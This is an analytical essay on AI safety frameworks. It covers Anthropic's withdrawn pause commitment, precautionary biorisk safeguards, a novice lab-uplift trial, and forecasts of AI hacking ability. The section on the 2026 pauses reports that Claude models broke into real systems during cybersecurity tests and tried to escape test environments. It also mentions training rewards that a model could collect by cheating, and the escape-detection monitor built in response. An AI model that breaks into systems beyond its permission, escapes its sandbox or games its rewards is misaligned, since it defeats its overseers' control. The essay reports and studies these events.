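An appendix on competitors still contains some promises to delay. They apply only to "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress. Doubling means two years of progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the rate makes it 81-fold (9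 × 9). In version 3.4, Anthropic added that the threshold is not met if AI is greatly speeding up research but other factors are slowing it by as much.

If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it must delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race with a careless rival. They also don't cover a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but could not automate AI research. For that threat, Anthropic promises to keep safeguards at least as strong as its existing ones.

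### The arguments over the change

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. Suppose Larch and a rival, Birch, each have a dangerous model with weak safeguards, and each model adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster. If Larch alone pauses and all its customers move to Birch, Birch's model gets twice the use and adds two points. The world is no safer, and Larch has lost the income that paid for its safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

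It also argues that nobody can yet specify which tests will show that a future model is dangerous or which safeguards will be enough, so a fixed list of controls may force a company to spend effort on the wrong ones. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay by the person who led the rewrite, makes this complaint, saying that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. On this view, the old text also misled readers into thinking that Anthropic had bound itself to stop.

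GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* partly accepts this. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make a commitment it would not follow, but that the overall effect depends on how Anthropic carries out the new policy and how other companies react.

The case against the change is that a promise to pause matters most when a valuable model is finished, the safeguards are late and a rival is close behind, and Anthropic has withdrawn its promise for exactly that situation. The remaining duty applies only when Anthropic has a lead, and that condition will seldom be met. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The appendix also requires clear evidence of a lead, so any doubt about competitors favours going ahead, and Anthropic judges the evidence.

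Any company can also make the collective action argument, and if two rivals each use the other as a reason not to pause, neither pauses. Anthropic has more reason than most to worry about this, because it wants others to copy it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls this strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and competition for staff and customers leads its rivals to adopt them. GovAI counts eleven other companies that adopted frameworks like Anthropic's after 2023. If a good example can spread this way, a weaker one probably can too.

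The timing also looks bad. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the old policy's first threshold for AI research, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. It concluded that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but said the judgment was more subjective than it would like. Critics can argue that Anthropic changed the threshold as its models approached it. Anthropic can answer that a threshold is a poor basis for a binding promise if nobody can tell where it lies. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model without waiting for the threshold to require one.

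How much one company's pause reduces risk depends on how much business it shifts to less careful rivals. If only half of Larch's customers move to Birch, the total risk falls from two points to one and a half. Anthropic's argument is strongest against an open-ended pause, which would give customers and staff time to leave, but it's weaker as a reason to make no unconditional promise at all. Anthropic could have promised to delay for a limited period, say six weeks, whatever its competitors did, and in November 2026 it imposed a delay of that length on itself.

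### Could anyone have predicted it?

GovAI's rubric covers feasibility and compliance, but neither SaferAI's scores nor the Future of Life Institute's grades included a probability that Anthropic would keep its promise. SaferAI gave its highest score to the May 2025 version, which lasted only nine months, so the score would have misled anyone who took it as a forecast of Anthropic's future policy.

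An attentive reader had some warning. Reliable refusal of harmful requests was still an unsolved problem in 2024, so a promise to wait for good safeguards could mean waiting indefinitely. The policy had also always contained an escape clause, which, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, said that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers were not making similar ones. By 2025 most of the industry had promised less than Anthropic or nothing at all. Anthropic had also loosened specific rules whenever it found them awkward.

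Knowing the outcome makes it easy to give these signs too much weight. The earlier revisions changed intervals, buffers and definitions, and Anthropic stated in the changelog for version 2.0 that the central commitment remained. A forecaster extrapolating from this record would have expected the details to become looser, but not necessarily the central commitment to be withdrawn. In late 2025, a forecaster could reasonably have considered withdrawal a serious possibility, but would have found it hard to predict when it would happen.

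The best evidence was inside the company. The person who led the rewrite had been pushing for the change for about a year before it took effect, so by the time Anthropic issued version 2.2, with the promise at the front, someone with enough influence to replace the promise was already trying to. A grader could not have learned this from the document alone, though an auditor who interviewed staff might have.

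### The pauses of 2026

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes what the company stopped as a result.

Anthropic halted outside parties' cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly halted its own. For several weeks it also paused the riskier parts of unreleased models' reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. During the pause it built a monitor that checks for a model trying to escape its test environment, blocks the attempt and alerts a person. It then adapted the monitor for training. By the end of August the evaluations and most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments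 were still on hold pending manual review or a better monitor.

Anthropic had also acted before those incidents became public. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could collect by cheating, and reinstated them only after the faults were fixed. The company also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new features.

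The promises to delay in version 3.4 did not require any of this. They apply only to models that can automate AI research, and Anthropic did not say that it had one. In other cases, the policy says only that the company would "strongly consider" pausing. Anthropic had also previously argued that there was no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety guardrails (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). So neither the policy nor the company's recent statements would have led a reader to expect what Anthropic did.

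The old promise probably would not have applied to these incidents, so the fact that Anthropic paused without it does not show that the promise made no difference. Its thresholds concerned weapons and AI research, while the incidents involved hacking by models that testers were running without the usual safeguards. The April work on security had not covered outside evaluations either, and no version of the policy had a rule for what went wrong.

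These pauses also differed from the kind that the 2023 promise was meant to cover. An outside commentary, *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, calls the halt to evaluations relatively minor and treats the training pause as the significant one, though apparently smaller than OpenAI's two-week pause. Anthropic did not say when its training pause began or how much of its training was affected. Stopping was also easier because Anthropic had been publicly embarrassed and its main rival was slowing down too. The pauses are good evidence that Anthropic will interrupt valuable work to fix a known fault, but much weaker evidence that it would hold back a finished model for months while competitors released theirs.

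Anthropic went further in November, when Amodei postponed the start of the next model's training to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He said that no specific incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to do AI research. Scripps News also describes a pause in general releases of new advanced models, but WPXI mentions only the delay in training.

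This delay is closer to what the original promise described, since Anthropic chose it in advance to improve its safeguards. It is uncertain how much the delay hurts Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leaders are so close, but Anthropic's newly listed shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors do not seem to have expected much damage.

In the same essay, Amodei called for laws to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic had promised to do roughly this on its own in 2023. The proposal fits the company's explanation for version 3.0, because a law would bind its rivals too. Amodei still describes stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, and he can reverse the new delay because it is his own decision. Anthropic may eventually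 make a firmer written commitment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the October Roadmap includes a plan for a policy on the pace of development.

The commentator thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes doesn't. The record supports this, but we can't tell from it whether the old promise made Anthropic more likely to do the right thing. That would require comparing how often Anthropic held back dangerous models with and without the promise in force. Anthropic says that while the promise stood, it never had to decide whether to pause alone and let rivals pull ahead. It did have ASL-3 safeguards ready when it decided to use them in 2025, and it credits the policy with forcing that kind of work to happen on time. The promise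 may have helped mostly by making people prepare, so that no pause was necessary.

### Promises at other companies

Stelling and colleagues found commitments weakening at other companies too. xAI's draft framework contained thresholds that are missing from the final version, so anyone who assessed the draft credited the company with rules it never adopted. A reader could find that change, or see that OpenAI had dropped its search for unknown risks, by comparing two documents, if someone had kept the older one. Anthropic's changelog makes such comparisons much easier than usual.

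A company can also ignore a promise without withdrawing it, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally describes a new model's abilities and how it tested them. The Seoul signatories were supposed to publish safety frameworks by a summit in Paris in February 2025, but only twelve policies had been published by that December, so at least eight of the twenty signatories still had none.

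These failures are in one respect worse signs than Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause. Publishing a model card or a policy document costs a large company very little and doesn't help competitors much. A company that doesn't do these things is unlikely to give up months of revenue when a threshold requires it. An appraiser can check within a year whether a company has kept its cheap promises, and broken ones should lower her confidence in the expensive promises more than kept ones raise it. By its own count, Anthropic met nearly all of its procedural promises in the policy's first year, but it still withdrew the promise to pause, which could have cost it the most.

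## Biological-risk safeguards adopted as a precaution, and the trial that tested the risk

A safety framework can also be too cautious, making a company restrict a model that would have done no harm. This mistake is hard to spot because nothing bad happens whether the safeguards worked or were unnecessary.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI faced this problem in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the company's fear that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. OpenAI therefore released it in four stages, starting with a version with 124 million parameters in February. Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters followed in May, August and November.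 Between stages, OpenAI monitored online forums for misuse, while outside researchers studied the models.

There was little sign of people misusing GPT-2. Some forum users talked about doing so, but they seemed to know little about machine learning, and such talk had declined by mid-May. With its last GPT-2 release, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, while acknowledging that it could not know of every threat.

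Within days of the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic language researchers had mostly reacted badly to the delay, with some claiming that OpenAI only wanted publicity. The nine quiet months that followed fit that view, but they also fit the view that the delay gave people time to prepare, or that GPT-2 was too unreliable to be much use to spammers. Solaiman and colleagues lend some support to the last explanation, since they found it difficult to get consistently convincing messages from such models without a lot of human checking. They also report that students had replicated GPT-2 and that one group had published a similar model, so OpenAI could not have prevented misuse for long by waiting. The episode did not discredit staged release, which some people still recommended four years later, according to *The Gradient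 of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### What Anthropic knew about Claude Opus 4

By 2025, a leading worry about AI was that it might help someone make a biological weapon. In May of that year, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards from its Responsible Scaling Policy. ASL-3 applies to models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use weapons of mass destruction.

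Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures. Separate AI models read users' requests and Opus 4's answers, and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic protects the model's weights from theft with more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its servers. Because the weights are a very large file, these limits give staff time to notice a theft.

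Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 without claiming to know that the model needed them. After releasing its previous model, it had decided to apply ASL-3 to its next leading model even if it had not yet established the need. It wanted the safeguards ready early and expected to improve them through use.

The tests then added to Anthropic's concern. In the most direct one, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model without safeguards. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave the control group an average of 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, 2.53 times as high. The table compares this result and the results of two long computer-based virology tasks with the limits Anthropic had set. Claude Sonnet 4 is a smaller model released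 at the same time.

| Test | Low enough to rule out ASL-3 | High enough to indicate ASL-3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial (score relative to control group) | 2.8 times or less | 5 times or more | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |
| First virology task | Below 50% | Above 80% | 55% | 83% |
| Second virology task | Below 50% | Above 80% | 63.5% | 72% |

In the planning trial both models were below the lower limit, but on the virology tasks neither was. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3 but could not tell whether Opus 4 did, because its ratio of 2.53 was too close to 2.8. That was sensible given such small groups. Anthropic reported both scores as accurate to within 13 points, and if they were off by that much in opposite directions, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. On the other hand, every participant, with or without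 AI, made critical errors.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight developers' biological tests. They concluded that the tests did not give strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic's decision largely justified, because the tests made the danger plausible and were too limited to rule it out. They also found some of Anthropic's numbers puzzling. Five times the control group's 25% would be 125%, which is impossible if the scale stops at 100%.

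### What OpenAI knew about ChatGPT agent

Two months later OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out long tasks by itself. It was the first product OpenAI classed as "High" for biological risk, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High capability as the ability to amplify existing routes to severe harm. In biology, this means a model could meaningfully help a novice cause such harm. The framework requires adequate safeguards before a model with High capability is released.

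OpenAI had less direct evidence than Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic, among seven developers, with a trial measuring how much better people do with a model's help. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) relies on sets of questions and expert opinion. The agent did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments. But when the biosecurity organisation SecureBio gave it ten hard questions that required searching the scientific literature, it answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts, who each spent three to five hours with the agent, thought it could greatly help graduate students who already had laboratory experience. They also found that it made mistakes that could set a less experienced user back by months.

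OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the agent had reached the threshold. It argued that its earlier models had been close to the threshold, and that a series of improvements could cross it even if each looked minor. This is a good reason to compare a new model with more than just the one before it. In *Risky Business*, the biosecurity organisation NTI recommends OpenAI's willingness to act without definitive evidence as a model for other developers.

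### "Cannot rule out" as a standard of proof

Anthropic calls the easier tests "rule-out" tests. They can show that a model is probably harmless, but not that it is dangerous. If a model does well on a "rule-in" test, it has very probably crossed the threshold. Rule-in tests are harder to run because they usually require trials with people. Many models do too well on the rule-out tests to be cleared, and at that point no one has yet run a rule-in test on them.

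A framework has to specify what happens to those models. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it explained that its policy required stronger safeguards both for models that had reached the threshold and for models it had not yet shown to be far enough below it. Opus 4 therefore needed the stronger safeguards unless someone could show that it was safe enough to release with the old ones, even if no one had shown that it was dangerous. OpenAI later applied a similar standard to hacking when it assessed GPT-6 Astra.

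The standard affects how much a company wants to find out. Suppose Larch can run a trial with 20 people or one with 600. If it needs safeguards only when a trial proves its model is dangerous, the small trial is the better choice if Larch wants to avoid them, because it will probably prove nothing. If Larch needs safeguards unless a trial shows that its model is safe, the small trial will leave them in place, so Larch has a reason to pay for the large one.

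Taken literally, though, "cannot rule out" would require safeguards on every model, since no test can reduce a probability to zero. In practice a company decides how small a chance of danger it will ignore, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave a figure. This leaves much to judgment. Anthropic, for example, ruled out the need for ASL-3 for Sonnet 4 even though both of the model's virology scores were above the rule-out limit.

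The standard can also stay in place indefinitely. Ho and Berg found that AI models had nearly reached the maximum score on most public biology tests. Once every new model does well on the tests used to rule out danger, a company can't use them to clear any model, even if the risk hasn't grown.

### A trial with 153 novices

Planning a weapon is much easier than making one, and neither company had watched novices attempt the laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) points out that the existing trials were also small and short. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment so far. The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by AI developers, helped fund the experiment and advised on its design, but had no authority over the design.

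The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to work with the internet alone and 77 to use AI models as well. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including the Opus 4 series, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI.

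Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions for reaching them. Assessors did not know which group a sample came from. The preregistered main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks.

Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to be statistically significant.

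So few people succeeded that the trial had little chance of detecting even a large effect. If AI doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, the measured difference between two groups of this size would still vary by chance, with a standard error of about 4.8 percentage points. To be significant at the usual 5% level, the measured difference would have to be at least 1.96 times that, or about 9.4 points. A true difference of 6.6 points would produce such a result only about 28% of the time. Hong and colleagues used a different calculation and put the chance of detection at about 36% for a slightly smaller effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, they would have needed about 320 people in each group.

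The result is still some evidence against a doubling of the success rate. These exact numbers of successes are about two and a half times as likely if AI made no difference as if it doubled the rate. Someone who thought those two possibilities equally likely before the trial should lower their probability of a doubling from 50% to just under 30%.

The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of some benefit at about 86%. This analysis deserves less trust than the main result because they chose it after seeing how few people had finished. But other data also suggest a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other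 group. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner in the cell-growing task.

The top of that interval is slightly below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable in its planning trial. But Anthropic compared scores for written plans, while Hong and colleagues compared success rates in a laboratory, so the laboratory trial does not show that Opus 4's risk was acceptable. It does make it less likely that a mid-2025 model would have transformed what a novice could do in a laboratory.

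The trial doesn't measure how likely a real attack would be. It was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. But participants could not study at home, and a determined attacker could keep going for longer than the trial's eight weeks. Participants may also have gotten less help from the models than the models could give. Many novices could not tell when an answer was wrong, and 40% of the AI group never showed the models a picture of their work. However, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more practice might not have helped much.

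The researchers and a separate panel of specialists and experienced forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices would finish, and also overestimated how much AI would help them. The researchers planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and the panel predicted 12% and 27%. This shortfall in capability makes precautions look excessive. It should also make appraisers cautious about relying on expert opinion when nobody has tried the task.

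### What developers concluded about later models

The trial tested 2025 models, and more capable ones followed. Anthropic now uses two biological and chemical thresholds, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In July 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5 as having crossed CB-1 but not CB-2, and it later gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same safeguards. OpenAI used almost the same wording for GPT-5 as it had for ChatGPT agent, and a year later it was still treating its new models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, as High. Anthropic had called the first ASL-3 safeguards provisional, but this kind of precaution has become normal.

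A company can treat a model as having crossed a threshold without being sure that it has, so the labels alone don't show that anyone has since proved the danger from novices. In June 2026 Anthropic judged, though it was uncertain, that Claude Sonnet 5 would give only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons. That judgment is consistent with the trial, but nobody seems to have published a comparable trial of the 2026 models.

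The evidence about skilled attackers is more worrying. Anthropic decided that its most capable model at the time, Claude Mythos 5, had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The novice trial offers little reassurance about such attackers. One explanation Hong and colleagues give for their result is that novices don't know what to ask or which answers to trust, and experts have neither problem.

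### The cost of acting too early or too late

Unnecessary safeguards still have drawbacks, because filters sometimes block legitimate biologists and use computing power. Anthropic expected the false alarms to affect little of its traffic and described the extra computing as moderate. It lets vetted organisations apply for exemptions, although applying is still a burden for a small laboratory. Much of the security spending would be useful even if the fear about biology proved wrong, because it protects the model weights from thieves with other motives.

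Whether these costs are worth paying depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose safeguards cost Larch $50 million a year. If its model is dangerous and has no safeguards, it adds a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an outbreak that costs $1 trillion, an expected loss of $1 billion. If the safeguards prevent half of that loss, they save $500 million, and Larch should install them if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. But if a dangerous model adds only a one-in-10,000 chance, the safeguards save $50 million and break even only if Larch is certain that the model is dangerous. A result like Hong and colleagues' should lower Larch's estimates of both the probability that the model is dangerous and the risk it would add if it were.

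If Anthropic had waited for such a result, Opus 4 would have gone without the added safeguards for nine months, and by then OpenAI had released GPT-5. A company that adds safeguards only after a trial proves the danger will usually be relying on evidence about an older model to protect its newest one. It can switch off an unnecessary filter in a day, but it can't recover stolen weights or take back advice that a model has already given.

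Anthropic and OpenAI were probably more cautious about novices than their mid-2025 models required. The decision was still reasonable given what they knew, and it meant the safeguards were already in place when models arrived that could help more skilled attackers. The companies planned less carefully for how the precaution might end. Anthropic said it might remove the ASL-3 safeguards if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold, but it did not say what evidence would be enough. It could have named a result in advance, such as a trial with several hundred people in each group that ruled out a doubling of the success rate.

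## Forecasts of AI hacking ability and Claude Mythos Preview

In the laboratory trial, AI helped novices less than experts had predicted, but forecasts of AI's hacking ability were too low. In November 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. Three months later it cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and by May 2026 two new models had exceeded the revised trend. One of them was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company decided not to release to the public.

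### Measuring hacking ability in hours

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains where these figures come from. AISI tests models on self-contained tasks in which they must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. It measures the length of each task by the time a human expert would need, regardless of how long the model takes. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and uses estimates for the rest. It then calculates a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, so AISI would expect it to succeed in four out of five attempts at similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

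METR applies the same idea to a broader range of software tasks, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each model's results, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%, and the choice between the two matters a great deal in a rule. Suppose a model has even odds of completing a four-hour task, and its odds double each time the task length halves. Its odds are then 2 to 1 at two hours and 4 to 1, an 80% chance, at one hour. The model therefore has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour.

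A single time horizon also doesn't show how much a model's success varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. A developer therefore can't assume that a model with a two-hour horizon will fail at a particular three-hour attack.

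AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the chunks of text a model reads and writes, to keep results comparable over the years. It fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date, and warns that the curve is not a prediction.

### How the trend broke

AISI's November estimate implied that the time horizon would grow by about 54% in five months, and its February estimate implied 109%. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. AISI does not know whether the two models are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

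AISI had checked whether its February estimate depended on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The check only guards against a fluke in the existing data, and a forecast that treated those figures as the full range of plausible future doubling times would have been wrong within about two months.

AISI also had too few hard tasks to show how far the two models exceeded the trend. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and the sixth as well after AISI removed the token limit. AISI has timed few people on these six tasks, so the tasks' stated lengths are also uncertain.

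The break from the trend was less obvious outside hacking. AISI calculated that METR's 80% horizon for software tasks had been doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024, and including Mythos Preview shortens this only to four months. Anthropic combined hundreds of benchmarks into an index of its own models' general ability. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that the index had recently been rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the recent period starts. That range is wide, and Anthropic says few of the benchmarks were hard enough to place the new model precisely. The evidence for a jump is good, but much stronger for hacking than for software work in general.

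### A simulated attack on a company

The short tasks each test one skill, whereas a real attack requires many steps in the right order. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which an attacker takes over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to do this. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the earlier models, completed 16 steps on average and never finished the attack. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished the attack in three of ten attempts.

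In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview had succeeded in six of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten. With so few attempts, two equally capable versions would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so the rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself. But the newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts.

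The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Anthropic also gave this stronger checkpoint to its partners. The partners therefore had a more capable model than the one in AISI's first report, although both had the same name. A framework that requires one test per named model would miss such an improvement.

These networks are easier targets than most real companies' networks. The model starts with access to the network, nobody defends it, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly defended networks, but can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

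Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports another objection from sceptics, that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks but no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic was far ahead of its rivals, but both models were well above AISI's trend, so it doesn't cast doubt on the jump itself. The lack of a catastrophe in the first weeks is also weak evidence, since criminals may be slow to adopt new tools.

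### What the forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) how high METR's 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

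On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Mythos Preview. This was above the public's median forecast and 18 minutes below the experts' median, with more than seven months of the year left.

The experts' median forecast implied that the horizon would double roughly every seven months. If it had kept doubling every 4.2 months, it would have reached about six hours by the end of the year, so the median expert seems to have expected progress to slow. The experts' longer-range forecasts also suggest a slowdown. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, but even doubling every seven months, the horizon would have reached that length in late 2027.

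The forecasters also had more information than people writing rules usually do, because Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview 13 days before the survey opened and described it as a large leap in ability. So some of the results the panel failed to predict were measurements of a model that already existed.

People who followed the recent trend more closely did better. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that two of its forecasters shortened their estimates of METR's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5. They too said that AI coding had progressed faster than they expected. But experts had overestimated how much AI helped novices in the laboratory, so an appraiser can't correct for experts' errors just by assuming that they always underestimate AI.

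### How large a safety margin has to be

If ability doubles every D months and a company reviews its models every T months, ability grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) between reviews. A threshold has to be lower than the dangerous level of ability by at least that factor, or a model could pass both between two reviews. The last column of the table assumes that ability doubles every three months, a rate nobody has measured.

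| Time between reviews | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 4 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 5.9 times | 16 times |

Anthropic's policy has moved from tests every three months to every six, and now to a Risk Report every three to six months. A planner who assumed an eight-month doubling time and tests every three months would have needed a margin of 1.3. With a 4.7-month doubling time and tests every six months, the margin has to be 2.4.

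Anthropic accepted the longer interval partly to avoid rushed tests. If ability doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by a further factor of 1.6 in the three extra months. The delay is worth it if rushed tests would have understated the model's horizon by more than that factor, compared with careful ones. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of rushed and careful tests that would show whether they do.

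Larch can apply the same arithmetic to time horizons instead of counting practice networks. Suppose it decides that serious danger begins at a time horizon of eight hours. If it reviews its models every six months and expects time horizons to double every eight months, its threshold can be no higher than 4.8 hours. If they double every 4.7 months, the threshold falls to 3.3 hours. If Larch also needs three months to build its filters after a model crosses the threshold, the margin has to cover nine months of growth, and at the faster rate the threshold falls to 2.1 hours.

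Measurement error lowers the threshold further. In November 2025, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is 2.2 times the central estimate. If Larch's tests are equally imprecise and it wants to allow for the top of the range, its threshold should be about one hour, an eighth of the level it considers dangerous. The best models would already have passed that threshold by 2026, so Larch would need its filters immediately. It might reasonably accept more risk, but it should state how much.

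The formula also assumes that ability grows smoothly, but it rises each time a company produces a new model. Mythos Preview alone doubled METR's record. Testing every new model before anyone uses it would catch a jump like that, but would not give Larch time to build its filters. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) partly addresses this problem. When the company publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report, it must publish a discussion of how that model changes the risks. If it decides that an internal model poses significant new risks, it must publish the discussion within 30 days of that decision.

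A margin calculated from a trend offers little protection if the trend breaks. A check METR used in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could partly address this. METR had already judged that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to pose certain serious risks. It extended that judgment to the new model because the model's time horizon was on the trend and OpenAI had made no changes critical to risk. A framework could require the same check, so that a result well above the trend automatically cancels the old safety judgment.

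In its 2025 policy, Anthropic asked that a model be "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds but did not put a number on that margin. Outsiders could not check whether a gap was large enough, or whether it should have widened when progress sped up.

### Why tests understate what a model can do

Some of the uncertainty comes from the limits testers impose. AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens is a fortieth of the 100 million it allowed in the simulated networks, and performance there was still improving at 100 million. AISI also uses simple supporting software. It accepts these restrictions because without the token limit the newest models succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon. The restrictions are sensible for comparing models, but an attacker has no reason to stop at 2.5 million tokens. A company that bases its threshold on such a horizon should treat it as a low estimate.

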